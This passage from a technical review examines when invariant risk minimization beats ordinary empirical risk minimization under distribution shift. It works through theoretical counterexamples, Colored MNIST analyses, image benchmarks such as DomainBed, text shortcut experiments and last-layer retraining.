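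In simulations with 20 features, four of them invariant, Zhou and colleagues compared an exhaustive search over feature subsets with faster methods. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as the exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. On the same data, exhaustive search was the most accurate, followed by beam search, greedy search, and checking features one at a time.

These simulations contain spurious features that look nearly invariant, but they are not instances of the hard problem in the theorem. The factor of 27 therefore comes from a comparison with particular algorithms and is not evidence that faster ones cannot exist. Exhaustive search is also practical at this size, because there are only 4,845 subsets of four features. The simulations used four environments by default, far fewer than the 17 that the full-rank condition would require. That condition applies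 to unknown mixtures, whereas the learner here only had to choose among separate features.

Diversity had the largest effect of the factors tested. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly chosen features from 20%, the same as random choice, to 100%. Raising n from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%, and raising the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold increased it from 75% to 93%.

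On Colored MNIST with γ = 0.4, they also varied the total number of training images. The greyscale model in the table receives no colour information, while the adversarial model receives it but learns to suppress it.

| Method | Accuracy under shift, 500 images | Accuracy under shift, 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
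| ERM | 69.0% | 90.0% |

IRM's gap to the greyscale model shrinks from 10 points to 2, and ERM's shrinks just as sharply, from 13 to 3, so most of the improvement may have little to do with invariance. The task is also easier than the original Colored MNIST, where perfect digit recognition gives only 75% accuracy.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy in settings that Zhou and colleagues describe as low and high in diversity.

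| Dataset | Method | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ERM | 54% | 76% |
| Colored MNIST | IRM | 61% | 84% |
| CelebA | ERM | 76% | 89% |
| CelebA | IRM | 82% | 90% |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 85% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68% | 84% |
| Waterbirds | IRM | 74% | 86% |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 79% | 87% |

Every method does better with high diversity, but this only weakly supports the theory. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the low-diversity setting has a strong spurious bias common to the environments (0.9), and the high-diversity setting has none. Reducing this shared bias helps any method, and ERM, which doesn't use environment labels, gains the most on both datasets. On Colored MNIST, the low-diversity setting has γ = 0, so comparing environments should reveal nothing about colour, yet IRM still beats ERM by 7 points, which must be due to something other than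 invariance.

Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating diversity before choosing a method. Their diagnostic trains a network by ERM, computes how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies between environments, and takes the median. If the median is small, they recommend collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more from the existing ones. This advice follows from the formula, but the diagnostic can miss the problem in the middle row of the eigenvalue table, where each spurious feature varies widely and one combination of them hardly varies.

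## Do the results hold outside the linear Gaussian model?

The case for ignoring spurious features does not depend on linear or Gaussian data, because the worst-case proofs by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues and by Koyama and Yamaguchi assume neither. The guarantees that IRM finds the right predictor are less robust. IRM has rarely beaten ERM on image benchmarks, though it did well in a recent text experiment that was close to the linear setting.

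### Non-linear mixing

Suppose the learner observes x = f(z_c, z_e), where f is any injective function, and may use a non-linear featurizer. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a featurizer for this case that switches between two behaviours. Around every training mean μ_e, and around its negative, they place a ball of radius √(εd_e) in the space of the spurious features, where ε is a number above 1. Then

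- if z_e lies inside one of the balls, the featurizer returns z_c, with zeros in place of z_e;
- if z_e lies outside all of them, it returns both z_c and z_e.

The classifier puts the optimal invariant weights on z_c and ERM's weights on z_e. The complete predictor is therefore the optimal invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside them.

Almost all the training data lie inside. If every spurious feature has variance 1, the squared distance between z_e and its class mean averages d_e, and with many features it rarely strays far from that average. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

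p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8),

and the IRMv1 penalty is at most of order p²(d_e + M), where M is the average squared length of the training means. Both bounds shrink exponentially as d_e grows. With 100 spurious features and ε = 2, the balls have radius 14.1, and at most one training example in about 270,000 falls outside. With two spurious features, as in the running example, the bound on p is 78%, so the theorem has no force there.

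In a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means and their negatives, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. A moderate distance is enough. If the means of the 100 features come from a standard Gaussian, two environments' means are typically about 14 apart. An example from a new environment is then typically √300, or about 17, from each training mean, which is outside the balls.

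The predictor can also do much worse than chance. Let w be ERM's weights on the spurious features, and suppose that in every training environment w·μ_e is at least 1 − γ times the value 2‖μ_e‖² that the best weights would give. If the new mean is −Σ α_e μ_e, with non-negative α_e, the signal m is at most

2‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² − 2(1 − γ) Σ α_e‖μ_e‖².

When the second term is large enough, the signal is at least two standard deviations on the wrong side of the threshold. The predictor is then wrong on more than 97.5% of examples, apart from the few inside the balls.

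The theorem is about the objective and does not establish which predictor training will find. The optimal invariant predictor has no penalty and almost the same training risk as the switching predictor, so their objectives are nearly equal. The switching predictor's advantage in risk is roughly proportional to p and its penalty to λp², so at a fixed λ it will often have the lower objective once d_e is large. But with fewer than 270,000 examples, the training data might not include a case where the two predictors differ. Which one training finds then depends on the network, its starting weights and the optimiser, none of which the theorem models. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM "fundamentally does not improve over ERM in this regime". That follows only if training tends to produce predictors like the switching predictor, which they do not show.

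Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the featurizer can in effect memorise them. Their own counterexample uses environments that overlap completely.

### Colored MNIST as two bits

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to three binary variables:

- the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability;
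- X1 equals Y, except that it has the wrong sign with probability α;
- X2 equals Y, except that it has the wrong sign with probability β, which depends on the environment.

X1 stands for whether the digit is below 5, and X2 for its colour. In the original Colored MNIST, α is 0.25, and β is 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

Under full IRM, which allows any classifier on top of the featurizer, the only feasible predictors are the constant zero and (1 − 2α)X1. The linear form, which IRMv1 approximates, requires only that rescaling the predictions cannot lower the risk in any environment. The two forms agree for linear featurizers in the Gaussian models, and with α = 0.25 they also lead to the same predictor here. The losses below are half the mean squared error.

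| α = 0.25 | ERM | Full IRM and linear IRM | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output if digit and colour both indicate +1 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output if the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1 | −0.31 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Training loss, β = 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Training loss, β = 0.2 | 0.269 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Test loss, β = 0.9 | 0.985 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

ERM follows the colour whenever the two signals disagree, so it gets 90% of the test labels wrong.

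Now let the digit be more reliable, with α = 0.1, and let β be 0.2 and 0.25 in training.

| α = 0.1 | ERM | Full IRM | Linear IRM | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output if digit and colour both indicate +1 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Output if the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Training loss, β = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Training loss, β = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
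| Test loss, β = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

Linear IRM relies on the colour more than ERM does. Raising λ in IRMv1 moves the solution from the ERM column to the linear IRM column, so a stronger invariance penalty makes the predictor less invariant. This harms only the predictor's confidence, because all three trained predictors take their sign from the digit and so get 10% of the labels wrong in every environment, including the test environment.

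We can work out when the extra solution exists. Call the two outputs in the table a and b, and let the output change sign when both bits do. The linear condition turns out to be linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies it at two values of β satisfies it at all of them. It reduces to two equations:

(b − a)[(1 − 2α)(a + b) − 1] = 0 and (1 − α)a² + αb² = (1 − α)a − αb.

Setting a = b gives the two predictors that full IRM allows. For α below one half, the alternative, a + b = 1/(1 − 2α), has real solutions only if α is at most about 0.146. So the 25% label noise in Colored MNIST is enough to remove the solutions that use colour, and linear IRM would have looked much worse with 10% noise. Adding environments doesn't help because, as Kamath and colleagues prove, any two distinct environments already determine the whole feasible set. Linear IRM selects the colour-dependent solution whenever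 the average β in training is below about 0.29.

They also trained networks with one hidden layer on the images, 100 times for each problem with random settings. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in test loss on the original problem, and the two were about equal on the version with 10% noise. IRMv1's failure was clearer when the networks processed colour separately from shape. Choosing the network with the best training objective worked poorly even on the original problem, where the chosen network had a higher test loss than always predicting zero. Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRM's settings using test accuracy.

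Sampling noise can also make the exact constraint fail. With α = 0.25 and β equal to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, both forms of IRM find the invariant predictor. When Kamath and colleagues changed the pairs (α, β) slightly, to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302), linear IRM returned the constant zero. Deviations of this size are expected with several thousand examples per environment. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates them, so λ should grow with the sample size, but there is no established rule for how fast.

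Even full IRM can choose badly among predictors that are all invariant. In another of their examples, two features each have a stable relation to the label, but the distribution of the second varies with a parameter θ between −1/6 and 1/3. The first feature gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second gives 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM picks the second feature, whose worst-case loss is 0.50. The Gaussian classification model avoids this problem because it fixes the joint distribution of the invariant features and the label.

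### When full IRM minimises the worst-case risk

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result that requires neither linear featurizers nor Gaussian data. They split the input into X1 and X2, and count as possible every environment in which Y has a given conditional distribution given X1. Their version of IRM requires the whole distribution of Y given the features to match across environments, and the featurizer can be any continuous function. Every solution then minimises the worst-case risk if

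- each featurizer that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all possible environments;
- the training environments together cover every value of X1;
- the featurizer has more outputs than X1 has dimensions;
- for squared loss, Y has a continuous density given X1, or for cross-entropy, at least two labels are possible at every value of X1.

The main step of the proof is to show that an invariant featurizer must ignore X2. Suppose its output differs between the inputs (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, x₂′). We can then build two possible environments in which X1 always equals x₁. In the first, X2 is x₂ when Y falls in some set N, and x₂′ otherwise. In the second, X2 is x₂′ when Y falls in N, and x₂ otherwise. When the featurizer returns its output for (x₁, x₂), Y is certain to be in N in the first environment and outside N in the second, so the featurizer is not invariant. Once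 X2 is excluded, minimising the training risk gives the best prediction from X1, which is also the best in the worst case.

The first condition is the main difficulty. In the linear Gaussian model, we can check it by counting environments. For continuous featurizers, Toyota and Fukumizu don't establish when it holds. The switching featurizer above shows what can go wrong, since it is almost invariant in the training environments but far from invariant in others. They also assume that the full problem is solved exactly, so their result doesn't cover IRMv1.

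### Labels that the invariant features determine

The last condition rules out classification tasks in which the invariant features determine the label. Such tasks are common, since a person who labels a photograph "cow" looks at the animal, not the grass. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues call invariant features fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. In the Gaussian model and the original Colored MNIST, the invariant features are only partially informative.

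In their simplest example, the invariant feature is a fair coin toss with values 0 and 1, and the label equals it. The spurious feature agrees with the invariant one with a probability that varies between environments but is always above one half. Consider a classifier that predicts 1 when

w₁x_inv + w₂x_spu ≥ (w₁ + w₂)/2.

Whenever w₁ exceeds the absolute value of w₂, the classifier makes no errors in any training environment. No classifier can do better, so it passes the invariance test for the error rate, and more environments of this kind would never rule it out. With weights 1 and 0.5, it is correct when the spurious feature is 0 or 1. But on a test example with x_inv = 0 and x_spu = 3, the weighted sum is 1.5, which exceeds the threshold of 0.75, so the classifier is wrong.

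What matters here is the support of each feature, meaning the set of values it can take. Ahuja and colleagues prove that for linear classification with fully informative features:

- if the invariant features can take new values at test time, and in training they are bounded and leave a gap on either side of the true boundary, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible worst-case error;
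- if neither group of features takes new values, both ERM and IRM succeed;
- if only the spurious features take new values, both ERM and IRM fail.

In the first case, a slightly tilted boundary fits the training data just as well, and test data may fall between the two boundaries. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because the coefficients learned over a limited range determine the line everywhere.

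To handle the third case, they add an information bottleneck, which penalizes predictors whose output has high entropy. In the example, if the two features agree 90% of the time, their joint entropy is 1.47 bits, while the invariant feature alone has an entropy of 1 bit and still predicts perfectly. The penalty therefore removes the spurious feature. In practice they add a multiple of the prediction's variance to the IRMv1 objective, since variance bounds entropy (a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance).

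Compression alone can also remove the wrong feature. Suppose the label depends, with some noise, on whether two fair bits are equal, while a single spurious bit matches the label more often than this rule does. The spurious bit is more compact, and only the invariance constraint rules it out. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend using both terms when the kind of task is unclear. The table gives their test accuracies.

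| Dataset | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Colored MNIST, fully informative digits | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| TerraIncognita (animals at camera traps) | 49.8% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| COCO (objects on coloured backgrounds) | 22.7% | 18.5% | 31.7% | 25.1% |

On the linear cows and camels task with three environments, ERM and IRM misclassified 42% and 45% of examples, while the bottleneck misclassified almost none, with or without the IRM penalty. With six environments, the bottleneck's error rose to 43% with the penalty but was only 2% without it. So combining the bottleneck with IRM doesn't reliably match the better of the two methods.

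The gains on photographs have not held up well. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports reruns for all four camera locations in TerraIncognita, whereas the figures above appear to cover only one. ERM averaged 49.0%, ERM with the bottleneck 50.3% and IRM with the bottleneck 42.8%. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, the averages were 67.1%, 65.6% and 58.1%, respectively.

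### Image benchmarks

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a standard way to compare methods designed for distribution shift on image datasets. Each dataset has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and the test environment is always left out of training. With careful tuning, ERM matched or beat these methods. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results in this setup, where accuracy averaged over five datasets is 63.3% for ERM and 61.6% for IRM. Most of that gap comes from DomainNet, the dataset with six environments, where ERM reached 40.9% and IRM 33.9%. Over the other four datasets, ERM averages 68.9% and IRM 68.5%.

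Later evaluations have mostly agreed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites similar findings from WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring shifts, and from federated learning. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives on motion-sensor data in two settings. None was significantly better than ERM overall in either setting, and several were significantly worse in one. The best alternative's 0.8-point gain was within chance variation. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) tested IRM on the worst-case data consistent with the assumed causal graph and the training data. IRM did much worse than earlier papers had reported, because those papers had tested it on one fixed environment.

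These results are a weaker test of the theory than they might seem. They average over domains such as cartoons and sketches rather than measuring the worst case, and nobody has established that the spurious correlations in these datasets reverse. The number of spurious features is also unknown and presumably far larger than the number of training environments (three to five), in which case the linear theory predicts that IRM will resemble ERM. Zhou and colleagues similarly point out that Colored MNIST has a strong shift in few dimensions, while shifts in DomainBed are subtle and high-dimensional. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that model selection and tuning can matter as much as the choice of method.

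### Shortcuts in text

The way the environments differ also seems to explain IRM's mixed record on text. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a study of natural language inference in which IRM hardly improved on ERM. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) note that IRM helped more in the same study when the environments differed in the strength of a known bias than when they were different genres of text. They build environments of the first kind for their own experiments.

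They keep DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, frozen and train only a linear layer on its 768 outputs, once by ERM and once by IRMv1. There are two training environments and three types of shortcut:

- **Label-generated:** they insert a word that matches the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word, and the word misreports that variable 1% or 10% of the time.
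- **Selection bias:** they leave the texts unchanged but select them so that an existing feature agrees with the label 70% or 90% of the time.

In the test data, the shortcut always indicates the wrong label. The datasets are Amazon book reviews (helpful or not), AG News articles (four topics) and IMDB plot descriptions (thriller or romance).

| Shortcut | Dataset | ERM, as in training | IRM, as in training | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
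|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label-generated | AG News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Confounding | AG News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Confounding | IMDB | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection bias | Amazon | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
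| Selection bias | AG News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection bias | IMDB | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM loses 2 to 12 points when the shortcut still works and gains 7 to 58 when it reverses. This fits the linear theory well. The two environments differ in essentially one shortcut, so the effective number of spurious features is close to one, and two environments may be enough. The non-linear counterexample also requires behaviour that switches around the training means, which a linear layer cannot produce. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the two environments more alike, IRM's advantage shrank, and with identical environments there would be no difference for it to detect.

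They then used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in online biographies. For each pair of professions, they selected the training data so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, and they reversed the association in the test data. Over ten pairs, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger when the professions were similar. For attorneys and paralegals, though, IRM raised accuracy only from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

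The last experiment inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive ones and Adam Sandler usually in negative ones. Unlike a neutral word, these names already had associations from pretraining. With λ = 100, IRM was more accurate than ERM on reviews with a misleading name (67.1% vs. 57.4%) but less accurate on unaltered reviews (71.6% vs. 75.9%). With λ = 10, its overall test accuracy was slightly higher than ERM's (74.5% vs. 73.9%), but it removed much less of the dependence on the names than with λ = 100.

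All of these environments were designed to expose the shortcut, so the study shows that IRM can work when someone already knows roughly what varies. It doesn't test environments that weren't designed for this purpose, or language models whose inner layers also change in training.

### Is only the last layer at fault?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, argue that networks trained by ERM may already contain the features they need, and that the weak point is the linear classifier on top. They trained an image network by ERM on the training environments, froze its features, and retrained only the last layer with labelled data from the test environment included. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods, and usually close to that of a network trained on all the environments from the start. Features from a pretrained network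 without this ERM training did worse, so having many features was not enough by itself.

The experiment shows that a good linear classifier exists, but finding it required test labels. Some of the gain may also come from correlations specific to the test environment. In the running example, a classifier refitted to reversed environment 1 achieves 1.3% error by using the spurious feature with its new sign, and no method could have learned that sign from the original environments. Still, the result suggests that the linear problem is relevant to deep networks, because once the network is frozen, the learner only chooses weights for a fixed mixture of features.

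IRM also does better in that setting. The table compares results for whole networks in the DomainBed setup with results Rosenfeld and colleagues report for linear classifiers on frozen features. The last column shows their method, domain-adjusted regression (DARE). Results are averaged over the test environments.

| Dataset | ERM, whole network | IRM, whole network | ERM, last layer | IRM, last layer | DARE, last layer |
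|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.5% | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.5% | 83.9% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.9% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 42.4% |

On DomainNet, IRM goes from 7 points behind ERM to 2 points ahead, so much of its poor record there may come from the difficulty of training a whole network with the IRM penalty. But the improvements over ERM in the last three columns are at most about 3 points, far less than the 10 to 15 points possible with test labels.

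DARE keeps the features that vary. It rescales each environment's features so that their covariance matrix is the identity, then fits one linear classifier to the rescaled data, requiring it to give every class the same probability at each environment's average input. For a new environment, it uses the average of the training rescalings. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this is worst-case optimal if the label depends on the rescaled features in the same way in every environment. Their result allows the new environment to shift without limit in directions where the training means varied, but only to a limited extent in others.

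A reversal breaks that assumption. If we adjust environment 1 of the running example in this way, the best weights are proportional to (1; 2, 0) before a reversal and (1; −2, 0) after it. A classifier fitted to environment 1 is then wrong 74% of the time in the reversed environment, even if the user knows the new covariance matrix exactly. DARE is better suited to changes in the scale or style of the features, which are plausible for cartoons and sketches. For correlations that reverse, Rosenfeld and colleagues' retraining result suggests that it is simpler to collect a small labelled sample from the new environment and refit the last layer.
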